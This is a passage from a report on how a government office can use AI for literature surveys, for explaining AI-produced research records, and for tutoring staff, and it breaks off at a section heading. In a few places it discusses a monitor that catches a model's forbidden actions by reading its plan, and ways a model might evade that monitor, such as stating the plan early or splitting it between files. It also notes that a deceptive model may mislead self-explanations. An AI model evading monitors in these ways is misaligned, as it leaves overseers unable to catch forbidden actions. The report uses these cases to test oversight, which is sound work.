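Screening results vary widely between studies. Huotala and colleagues (October 2026) compared eight new models with seven older ones on reviews in software engineering. The new models scored only slightly higher on average (0.365 versus 0.347, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). Results differed more between reviews than between models. The researchers conclude that models are not ready to replace people at screening.

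A month earlier, Zabaleta and Lin had found that spelling out the criteria for inclusion and exclusion raised their models' scores by 28.8 per cent over a generic prompt. Reviewers can also choose how strict to be. In their test, the setting with perfect recall spared people about 90 per cent of the reading, and accepting 98 per cent recall raised that to 94 per cent. A person has to make this choice, because it depends on how much harm a missed paper would do.

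*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reported much better results in 2025 for a system called otto-SR, on 32,357 records from five reviews. The system found 96.7 per cent of the relevant papers and graduate-level researchers found 81.7 per cent, with nearly the same specificity. The results may be better partly because medical reviews often have clear criteria, such as randomised trials of one drug in adults, while people can disagree about what counts as a "test of AI monitors". A model may also have seen a published review during training and so have had the answers in advance, which Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, list among the concerns about evaluating language models. Results from 2024 are only of historical interest, such as a test cited by Huotala and colleagues in which GPT-4 found 42 per cent of the relevant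 papers and GPT-3.5 found 18 per cent.

The office's subject is closer to software engineering than to medicine, so it shouldn't count on 96.7 per cent. It can test the tool on a few hundred of its own abstracts that two analysts have already screened, and decide beforehand what score would make it drop the tool. Cochrane has done this for a study that tries AI tools on about 15 of its review updates. Flemyng's *Right tool, right job* gives the rule for screening, which is to stop using a tool if its measured recall is below 80 per cent or the upper end of its margin of error is below 95 per cent. A few hundred abstracts might contain only ten relevant ones, which is too few to distinguish 80 per cent recall from 95, so the analysts should add known relevant papers to the test.

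### Extracting findings

The next step is to fill in a table with a row for each of the 95 papers. The columns might be the monitor, the model it watched, the number of attempts, the share caught, who ran the test and what went wrong.

Models fill in some columns much better than others. Zabaleta and Lin had 22 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) extract six kinds of information from 888 papers. The best got the publication year right 97 per cent of the time, but the best recovered only 25 per cent of the limitations and 30 per cent of the results that human annotators had recorded. What the models did extract was often correct, so the table would look fine to someone who had not read the papers. In a separate test of the whole process, 33 papers reached the extraction stage and only four were correct in every field. Zabaleta and Lin also tested commercial models,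 but only on the four simpler fields, so stronger models may do better on limitations.

Other evaluations mostly test the extraction of more definite facts. Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *OpenExtract*, report precision and recall above 0.8 in a digital health review. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* found accuracy of about 73 to 75 per cent on its two main datasets, and judged the extraction of numbers still inadequate. In the otto-SR study, the system extracted 93.1 per cent of 4,495 data points correctly, compared with 79.7 per cent for people, so human extraction is an imperfect benchmark too.

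The office most wants to know how monitors have failed, and models were worst at filling in this sort of column. An analyst could read the results and limitations of all 95 papers in about four working days, at 20 minutes per paper. AI can fill in the other columns, as long as someone checks the numbers that will go in the briefing.

### Putting the findings together

Thomas and Hair remind reviewers that "summarisation is not synthesis". A summary restates what each study found, while a synthesis works out what the studies support together, given their quality and disagreements. According to Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, the RAISE guidelines rule out using a language model to combine numerical results across studies. An ordinary statistics program can do that after a person decides which studies are similar enough to combine.

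AI summaries often state a study's conclusions more broadly than the study supports. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. It looked for three changes: dropping a quantity, so that a finding about 75 per cent of participants becomes one about "patients"; turning the past tense into the present; and turning a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarized them, 65 of its summaries did, and 80 did when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. With the same instruction, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek and fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries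 as in summaries by human experts.

These models are old and differed widely, so the office should test whichever model it uses. The error is easy to spot when the original sentence is alongside. For example, "The monitor caught 47 of 50 attempts by one model" becomes "monitoring catches sabotage", and then "developers should rely on monitoring".

Weak studies can also end up counting as much as strong ones. Suppose nine developers each test their own monitor on 20 attempts and catch 95 per cent, while an independent laboratory runs 2,000 attempts and catches 70 per cent. A tool that counts studies will report that nine out of ten found monitoring highly effective, and the average of the ten percentages is 92.5. Weighting by the number of attempts gives 72 per cent. Who ran each study matters too, because the developers had a reason to choose easy attempts. A phrase like "most studies find",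 with no mention of how large the studies were or who ran them, is a sign of this error.

AI can help grade studies where a good checklist exists. *PARIS* (2026), a paper on running whole reviews with AI agents, cites a 2024 test in which 84.5 to 89.5 per cent of language models' judgements about bias in 30 clinical trials were correct. But those models applied a standard medical checklist, and the office would probably have to write its own checklist for tests of monitors.

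A report can also cite every source correctly and still mislead because of what the agent read first. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 200 medical questions with a fixed set of studies for each, and changed only the order of the studies. They scored the evidence from −1 (entirely against) to 1 (entirely in favour). Putting favourable rather than unfavourable studies first changed the average score of the studies the models read by 0.24. A statistical correction cut the difference to 0.15, but it requires a fixed set of documents and a log of how likely the agent was to open each one. A simpler precaution is to run the search twice, once for evidence that monitors work and once for evidence that they fail, and have an analyst compare the two lists.

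### Checking each citation against its source

A citation can fail because the paper doesn't exist, or because it exists but doesn't support the claim. Invented references now appear in published papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references were untraceable even before chatbots, because of misprints and gaps in databases, so the team counted only the excess over that earlier rate. They estimate that papers added to four large collections in 2025 contained nearly 147,000 invented references. Most of the affected papers had only a few, mixed in with real ones. Peer review removed few untraceable references, as 85 per cent of those in 2,241 biology preprints were still there when the papers appeared in journals.

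Invented references are still becoming more common. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* that found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. The office can therefore copy an invented reference from a real paper, even if its own tools never make one up.

For each claim in the briefing, the analysts can proceed like this:

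1. Look up the title in a database such as OpenAlex or Crossref. If nothing turns up, search by hand before calling the paper an invention, because automated checkers can mistake a real but badly indexed paper for a fake, as *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) warns.
2. Compare the authors, year and identifier with the database entry. A real title with the wrong authors often means that a model filled in the details.
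3. Have the tool give the exact passage behind the claim, and let ordinary software confirm that the passage is in the paper.
4. Read the passage with the paragraphs around it, and judge whether it supports the claim as the briefing words it.

Software can do most of the first three steps. The last step needs a person, or at least an AI reviewer whose error rate the office has measured. At ten minutes per claim, a briefing with 40 claims takes less than seven hours.

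### Retractions and keeping the survey current

Journals retract papers that turn out to be fraudulent or badly wrong, but models may have learned from the papers and not the retractions. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that about a third of 38,422 retracted papers are in one widely available training collection. In 79 per cent of the cases checked, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three offline models about 161 prominent retracted papers, and they answered more than 80 per cent of the time that the paper had not been retracted. Asking a model is therefore unreliable, but looking the paper up in OpenAlex works well. OpenAlex flagged 392 of a random sample of 397 retracted papers that it lists. The office should look up every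 paper in its table there, and do so again on the day it sends the briefing.

New papers can also change a survey's answer. The otto-SR team used their system to redo and update 12 Cochrane reviews, and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. After people checked the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025) relays a report in *Nature* that the reproductions took two days, that one update took 20 minutes, and that sceptics urged caution.

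The office keeps up by rerunning the saved searches each week, screening only the new abstracts, and adding rows to the table. An analyst should look at any new paper that reports a failure or tests the developer's own method, and decide whether the briefing has to change. The briefing should give the date of the last search.

The tools change too. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz tell reviewers to record the model version and the prompts, and to ask whether a tool's performance can change over time. If a supplier updates the screener in week four and it then marks fewer papers as relevant, the analysts won't know whether researchers have published less or the tool has become stricter. They can find out by running the new version on the original 5,000 abstracts and comparing its rejects with the old version's.

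## Explaining AI-produced results so that people can use them

The literature survey shows the invented office where other people's monitors have failed, but not why the developer's own results hold. The safety case depends on about 40 records, most of them the work of AI agents, and somebody in the office has to be able to answer the minister's questions about them. Researchers call this work *distillation*, which means rewriting research so that others can understand it with less effort. (Machine learning engineers also use the word for training a small model on a large model's output, which is unrelated.)

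A distillation has worked if a reader who had no part in writing it can explain the result, apply it to a new case and criticise it. One reason to test what readers can do is Avigad's (2026) argument, in *Mathematical Understanding*, that a theory of mathematical understanding should be a theory of abilities. He notes that mathematicians can check a proof line by line and still feel that they haven't fully understood it. He quotes Henri Poincaré, who wrote that most people also want to know why the steps come in one order and not another.

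### Research debt and credit for explaining

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) compares learning a research field to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller, and calls the missing work of explanation *research debt*. An author explains a result once, but a poor explanation takes extra time from every reader. Suppose each analyst needs eight hours to understand an unexplained record, and a colleague could spend 15 hours writing an explanation that cuts this to two. With ten readers, the office spends 35 hours instead of 80. With only two, it spends 19 instead of 16, so it would do better without the explanation.

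Olah and Carter thought that explaining an idea well often means transforming it, which can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it. They therefore doubted that research groups could hand the work to less skilled people. They thought distillers, the people who do this work, were scarce mainly because they had no career path and other researchers did not count their work as a real contribution.

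AI makes it easy to draft an explanation, but the draft may not be much use. Cohn (2026) finds in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions, which are often cryptic and full of elaborate calculations. Some of the difficulty is predictable. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports an experiment on propositions from Euclid's *Elements* in which AI proofs tended to derive results from foundations where people would cite a known result. A reader who expects this can skip those derivations.

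AI prose can also be too polished. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) observes that human authors leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Readers can use these to see where to slow down. An AI-polished proof may present the routine and difficult steps as equally easy, which makes it pleasant to read but hard to learn from.

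Tao's main argument is that mathematicians should change what they give credit for. He describes five stages: mathematicians prove a result, verify it, write it up clearly, digest and accept it, and work it into the definitive theory of the field. They used to give most of the credit for the first stage because proofs were scarce. Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can take them through the other four stages, so he wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing, publication and the final stage, which he calls *canonicalization*. In that stage, mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, connect it to related results and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof".

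Avigad gives an example of what a "right proof" might be, though he does not use Tao's term. If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1², 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². School algebra proves this, because (a² + b²)(c² + d²) equals (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)², but a reader can check that formula without any idea of where it came from. Another proof uses complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. The square of the length of a + bi is a² + b², and the length of a product is the product of the lengths, so the result looks like a simple fact about lengths. This proof also makes it easy to see why 65 equals 8² + 1² as well. Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, and multiplying it by 3 − 2i, which has the same length as 3 + 2i, gives 8 − i.

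Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that mathematicians should regard a proof nobody can explain as incomplete even if a computer has verified it. His rule for publication may be too strict. Readable accounts of the Riemann proof followed because Alpöge had released code that he could not yet fully explain. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) proposes releasing AI-generated documents first. Groups would then digest them openly, work out which ideas were already in the literature, and publish the digested version as a paper. The paper would still meet Tao's standard, and people who could explain the raw result would have access to it.

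### How Tao digested the Jacobian counterexample

Tao had done a digestion of his own in July. The Jacobian conjecture, then 87 years old, was about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. If it is never zero, the map can be reversed in a small neighbourhood of any point. The conjecture was that the whole map can then be reversed by another polynomial map.

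On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A short calculation confirms the determinant and the three values. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published a computer-checked version, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated the same day.

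The calculation gives no hint of how anyone could have found the map. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that the determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18, with 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, and every one of them vanishes. Other people had already explained the example in geometric terms. The day after the announcement, Tao rewrote the explanation with little algebraic geometry and as few "miracles" as he could manage:

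1. He split the problem into three requirements. The map must be reversible near every point, it must send several points to the same place, and its starting space must be ordinary three-dimensional space, up to a polynomial change of coordinates.
2. For the map, he used multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them can belong to the linear factor. For example, (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is t − 1 times a quadratic, but also t − 2 times a different quadratic, and t − 3 times yet another. So three starting points lead to the same cubic.
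3. He allowed only pairs in which the two factors share no root. If such factors change slightly, their roots move only slightly, so one can still tell which root came from the linear factor and recover both factors from the cubic. This makes the map reversible near every point.
4. The two factors have five coefficients between them, and a condition that he used to enforce step 3 removes one dimension. The four-dimensional space that remains is not equivalent to ordinary space, so Tao took a three-dimensional slice of it. Up to symmetry there are only three kinds of slice, and one kind works.
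5. To show that it works, he looked at the linear factor's leading coefficient, *a*. When *a* is not zero, three of the five coefficients determine the other two. When *a* is zero, the equations for two of the remaining coefficients reduce to bc = 1 and b²c = 1, and the only solution is b = c = 1. Tao worked out what happens as *a* shrinks towards zero and found three coordinates that cover both cases. In these coordinates, multiplication turns into Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes.

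Tao's account replaces 1,329 apparent coincidences with one main surprise, that the slice in step 4 is equivalent to ordinary space. Tao writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this equivalence, so readers know where the account is still weak. By November, *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) could state the idea in one sentence: three-dimensional space is the space of cubics with one simple root marked, and the map removes the mark.

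The AI's help with the explanation was modest. Tao disclosed that he had used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. Alberto, who writes a newsletter about AI, read through the exchange and reports that Tao wrote thousands of words in it. On a programming forum, lukebuehler admired Tao's short, pointed questions, and another commenter replied that this would not work for them in theoretical physics because they could not evaluate the answers. The same limit applies in the office, where an analyst who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one will get much less out of the same chatbot.

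Other mathematicians have since used the cubic idea. *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) factors a cubic in a similar way to build a counterexample in a number system where 1 + 1 = 0. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) gives a general scheme that recovers Alpöge's map and produces others. Confirming that the determinant is −2 would not have been enough to produce either result.

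The best proof for explaining a result may be different from the original one. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from the fact that the third coordinate of Alpöge's map factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z), which cannot happen in a reversible polynomial map. The method is to choose a polynomial that factors and try to build the rest of a map around it.

### Teaching people what a machine knows

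Alpöge's map was at least written in notation mathematicians already used, but AI systems may also have knowledge that nobody has put into words. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people some of what was known by AlphaZero, a program that had reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. They represented each concept as a direction in the program's internal numbers. They kept the concepts that were present in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that helped another AI system solve chess positions.

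Four grandmasters then solved puzzles chosen to illustrate three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The team counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in each phase |
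|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together the grandmasters gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lessons and 24 afterwards. One concept was to provoke small weaknesses and then exploit them. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop just to make the opponent advance a pawn, then retreated. The advanced pawn made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another grandmaster studied a concept about valuing space over material but did not learn it. This grandmaster found the right move in one puzzle before the lesson but not in another after it.

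This evidence is encouraging but thin. All four players had the lesson, so the study cannot show how much they would have improved from practice alone, and the researchers acknowledge that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty. Grandmaster 4 improved by one puzzle. The scoring may have understated what the players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Using new puzzles in the last phase was a good design, since the players could not succeed by remembering the answers.

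Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, later proposed that language models explain themselves in conversation. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that tracks what the user knows and finds confusing, offers clarifications unprompted, and helps the user understand how the model works. For example, a chess model might detect that a player understands sacrifices but not slow positional play, and design puzzles to suit.

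Their position paper reports no experiment with people. They admit that such conversations are hard to evaluate, because the user's replies are part of the method and each conversation goes differently. They suggest having the model write a summary at the end, so that people have something to share and dispute. They also warn that the approach may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and that examining a model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. The office could therefore use such a conversation to learn how the developer's monitor works, but shouldn't accept the account the developer's model gives of itself as evidence that the model is safe.

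### The illusion of understanding and three tests for it

An analyst who has had a clear, patient conversation with a chatbot will probably feel well informed, but may not be. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that AI tools could give scientists *illusions of understanding*, leading them to believe they understand more than they do. The problem is older than AI. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026), Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil think that most scientists have these illusions most of the time, and that precise mathematical and computer models make the problem worse, because a model that predicts well seems to have identified the cause.

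Hard work does not always remove the illusion. In 2004 a mathematician announced a colleague's proof of the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, and reported spending about a hundred hours checking every detail and finding it correct. According to a discussion on Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*, the proof had a flaw, which the colleague then tried to repair. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

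The office therefore needs tests that do not rely on how sure the reader feels. Suppose the developer's agents report that a monitor reading only the last 2,000 words of a model's work catches 96 of 100 forbidden actions. The AI-written explanation is that the model writes out its plan just before it acts. Analysts who have read this can take three tests:

1. *Explain-back.* The analyst closes the file and explains the result to a colleague, who asks questions that the text doesn't answer, such as why the last 2,000 words work better than the first. Tao's expert-level talk is a demanding version of this test. A fluent speaker can pass an easy version by repeating the text.
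2. *Predicting a changed case.* The analyst writes down what will happen if the model states its plan 5,000 words before it acts. If the explanation is right, the monitor should miss most of these cases, because it never reads the plan. Somebody then runs the experiment. If the monitor still catches 96, either the analyst has misunderstood the explanation or the explanation is wrong. A yes-or-no prediction has a 50 per cent chance of being right by luck, but five in a row have only a 3 per cent chance.
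3. *Finding a planted error.* A colleague prepares a copy in which one step is false. It might add that the result also holds for models that keep their plans to themselves, although the monitor would then have no plan to read. Some analysts should get a copy with no error, so that nobody scores well just by being suspicious.

The changed case is the most useful of the three, because it tests the explanation as well as the reader. It also takes the most work, and it is effective only if the change affects the part that the explanation relies on. In *Don't forget the world outside the lab*, a reply to Shiffrin and colleagues, Bachmann, van Maanen and colleagues (2026) argue that applied problems and other disciplines can expose illusions of understanding, since researchers tend to overestimate how far their results hold outside the laboratory. So the changed cases should preferably come from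 a colleague in another field. A security analyst might ask about a model that splits its plan between two files, which the developer's agents may never have tried.

Taking the tests also helps people learn. Cohn argues that, however good the teacher, people gain a deep understanding only by questioning ideas and reconstructing them for themselves. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the Fields medallist Martin Hairer does something similar when he writes with AI. He tries to break the argument, traces its sources and rewrites it in his own words. An analyst who distils a record could do the same, then test two colleagues on the result. If both fail at the same place, the analyst should rewrite that part.

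### Whether a proof has to give insight

People disagree about how much explanation matters once a result is known to be true. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that an answer alone doesn't solve a mathematical problem. Their *After Math* (2026) distinguishes a *logical* proof, which a machine can check, from an *intelligible* one, which gives people ideas they can share and build on. Mathematicians used to get both together, because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without grasping some of the ideas behind it. De Toffoli and Duede accept that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result makes the result certain, but they doubt that it has given mathematicians the understanding they wanted. They don't think an intelligible argument is enough on its own either, since a grand idea with an incomplete proof can also block progress.

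De Toffoli and Duede took a harder line after the Riemann announcement. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they stress that a proof lets people see for themselves that a theorem is true. Mathematicians routinely rely on results outside their own expertise, so this is more an ideal than a description of what they do, as De Toffoli and Duede partly concede.

There is a good case that people can use some results without an explanation. The hundreds of theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold whether or not anybody can explain why it is true. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) suggests that proof became so important because it was the only scalable way to check an intuition. If so, a proof checker can do the checking, and mathematicians can look for insight elsewhere. In the 1970s, mathematicians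 used a massive computer calculation to give the first proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ. Avigad quotes William Thurston, who thought the controversy over that proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness and reflected a desire to understand it. That suggests people could rely on the theorem while still wanting a better proof.

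Cohn disagrees that truth and understanding can be separated so neatly. He argues that people who lack understanding usually ask the wrong question, so a correct answer helps them less than they expect. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) takes the middle position that a proof should ideally exist in two versions, a traditional one for people and a formal one for machines.

Verifying that a result is true seems to be enough when someone uses it exactly as stated. For example, a number theorist might need the Riemann hypothesis as a premise, and its statement is precise and covers every case the theorist will use it for. But with a safety case, even if the monitor caught 96 of 100 forbidden actions in the tests, the minister wants to know whether it will catch actions that nobody has tested, by a model that may behave differently after release. Extending the result to those cases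 requires some idea of why the monitor worked.

The office can sort its 40 records in the same way. Some only contain facts about the tests, such as how many attempts the developer ran, and the office only needs to check those. Others support a claim about what will happen outside the tests, and somebody in the office has to understand them. Suppose there are eight of these. If an analyst spends three days distilling each one and two colleagues each spend half a day being tested on it, the work takes 32 working days. If nobody can pass the tests on one of the eight, the office should tell the minister that this part of the argument depends on a result that no one in the office understands.

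## Teaching researchers and officials new subjects quickly

An analyst can fail those tests because the explanation is poor or because the analyst doesn't know enough to follow a good one. A lawyer who has never studied statistics will struggle to understand the developer's monitoring results, however well a colleague rewrites them. The invented office has no time to recruit, so some of its analysts must learn the basics of statistics, machine learning or computer security on the job, probably with an AI tutor. A briefing can prepare a minister for one decision, but analysts also have to understand records that nobody has briefed them on.

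AI tutors have raised test scores in some trials and made little difference or lowered them in others. The effect seems to depend largely on whether learners use the tool to think more or to think less.

### A training programme in five steps

Suppose the lawyer reads that a monitor catches 95 per cent of forbidden actions and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless ones. The lawyer concludes that about 95 per cent of alarms are real. This is a common mistake, and here a serious one, because only one action in 10,000 is forbidden. A programme to correct it could go like this:

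1. *Diagnose.* The lawyer answers 20 questions on the subject without help, and the tutor receives the wrong answers. They show that the lawyer can work with percentages but ignores how rare forbidden actions are.
2. *Set a target task.* A colleague picks a job from the developer's file, such as working out what share of a monitor's alarms are real and explaining the answer to someone else.
3. *Practise with hints instead of answers.* The tutor asks how many of a million actions are forbidden (100), how many of those the monitor catches (95), and how many harmless actions it flags (9,999). The lawyer does each sum and finds that fewer than 1 per cent of alarms are real.
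4. *Test without the tool.* The lawyer closes the chat window and gets a new problem, in which the monitor raises a false alarm on only one harmless action in 10,000. Now just under half of the alarms are real.
5. *Return after a delay.* A week later the lawyer gets another problem of the same kind, mixed in with others, and goes back to practising if it goes badly.

### The evidence for each step

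*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a trial by the company Handshake AI, gave 2,383 students a diagnostic test of 27 practice questions for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. Human or AI tutors then planned an hour's teaching around each tutored student's mistakes. On a second test, students with AI tutors had improved by about 6 percentage points more than students with no tutor, or one and a half to two extra right answers. Human tutors did about as well as AI tutors overall, although the trial did not establish that the two were equivalent on the verbal questions.

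The students without a tutor watched unrelated videos, so an hour with a good textbook might have helped as much as the tutor did. Students in every group also took the first test and spent five minutes on their mistakes, so the trial supports diagnosis and tutoring together but can't show what the diagnosis added.

The evidence for setting a target task is indirect. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers wrote learning objectives and opening questions before each lesson. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study in Arizona in which teachers chose the problems that their pupils solved with an AI tutor called Goblins. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week did better on the year-end test than similar pupils who solved fewer, but they may have been more motivated. Neither study gave a target task to some learners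 and withheld it from others.

There is better evidence on hints. In autumn 2023 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. As Knowledge at Wharton describes it, one group practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, a second used a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints, and a third had only the usual books and notes. The practice took up four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results:

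| Group | Practice problems solved, against books and notes | Later test without AI, against books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that gave answers | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | No different |

Pupils given hints avoided the harm but learned no more than they would have from books. Newer models may be better teachers than the GPT-4 system in this trial. The timing of the help may matter too. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut et al., 2026) reports a Tennessee experiment in which AI help after a mistake made the pupil's next attempt more likely to be right. Requiring pupils to get three answers in a row right did not by itself improve their scores on a later test. Combining this rule with the AI help produced some gains on the practised material, but these were only marginally significant.

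The Turkish results also show why the office needs the fourth step, since the pupils who had used the hints seemed to be doing very well until the test. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help in the middle phase later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the AI did not necessarily cause that gap. But scores with AI also overestimated how well people later did without it, so an office that judged its training by practice scores would overestimate how well its trainees could work on their own.

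Two programmers can produce equally good work with AI although only one has learned to do it unaided. Competitive programming gives some idea of how a supervised test can reveal the difference. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of an online practice site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The results are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI alongside their own practice and excluding those who used it as a substitute.

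*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) asked 55 participants to recall a line of code that they had just submitted. Immediately afterwards, 85 per cent of those who had worked without AI recalled one accurately, compared with 48 per cent of those who had used it. After 48 hours the figures were 65 and 45 per cent. The gap in accurate recall had narrowed, but the share of AI users who could not recall any line had risen from 24 to 41 per cent, while among the others it stayed at 4 per cent. Remembering a line of code isn't the same as understanding it, but someone who remembers nothing of their own work will have trouble defending it.

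Gains from AI can also last. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an AI assistant raised participants' scores when they later worked without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain lasted mainly for people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they lost access. These trials measured retention but did not test whether a return session improves it, so the office should use its fifth step mainly to find out who has forgotten.

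### Three trials with different results

Google and its partner Fab AI ran their trial in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone in late 2025. They randomly chose half of 48 mathematics classes, with 1,763 pupils between them, to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that teaches through questions. Teachers in both groups got the same training. For eight weeks, the chosen classes were meant to use Gemini in half their lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed it.

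The Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations (SD) ahead. The SD measures how spread out scores are, and researchers use it to compare results from different tests. On a test with an SD of 15 points, 0.26 SD is about 4 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

Google also expresses this gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning, which sounds much bigger because it implies that a typical pupil in low- and middle-income countries gains only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD in a year. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, which would move an average pupil to somewhere between roughly the 51st and 69th percentiles. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

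*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already had daily remedial sessions. The researchers randomly picked year groups to spend those sessions on Khan Academy exercises, with Khanmigo one click away and set up to coach pupils without giving them the answers. Other year groups kept their usual sessions, which often used other mathematics software.

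Pupils assigned to the programme gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move the median pupil to the 52nd or 53rd percentile. Earlier studies suggest that Khan Academy's exercises produce similar gains without an AI tutor. Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 per cent of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial is therefore better evidence about practice software than about conversation with an AI tutor.

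The worst result came from the University of Maryland, where Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025 (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). They randomly gave half of the instructors a chatbot that could draw on their course materials. In courses that had classes with and without the chatbot, students with access to it got final grades 0.37 SD lower, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Across all courses the difference was 0.29 SD and only marginally significant. Students with access also participated much less in online activities such as quizzes and discussions (by 0.90 SD), and the estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

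### Why the results differ

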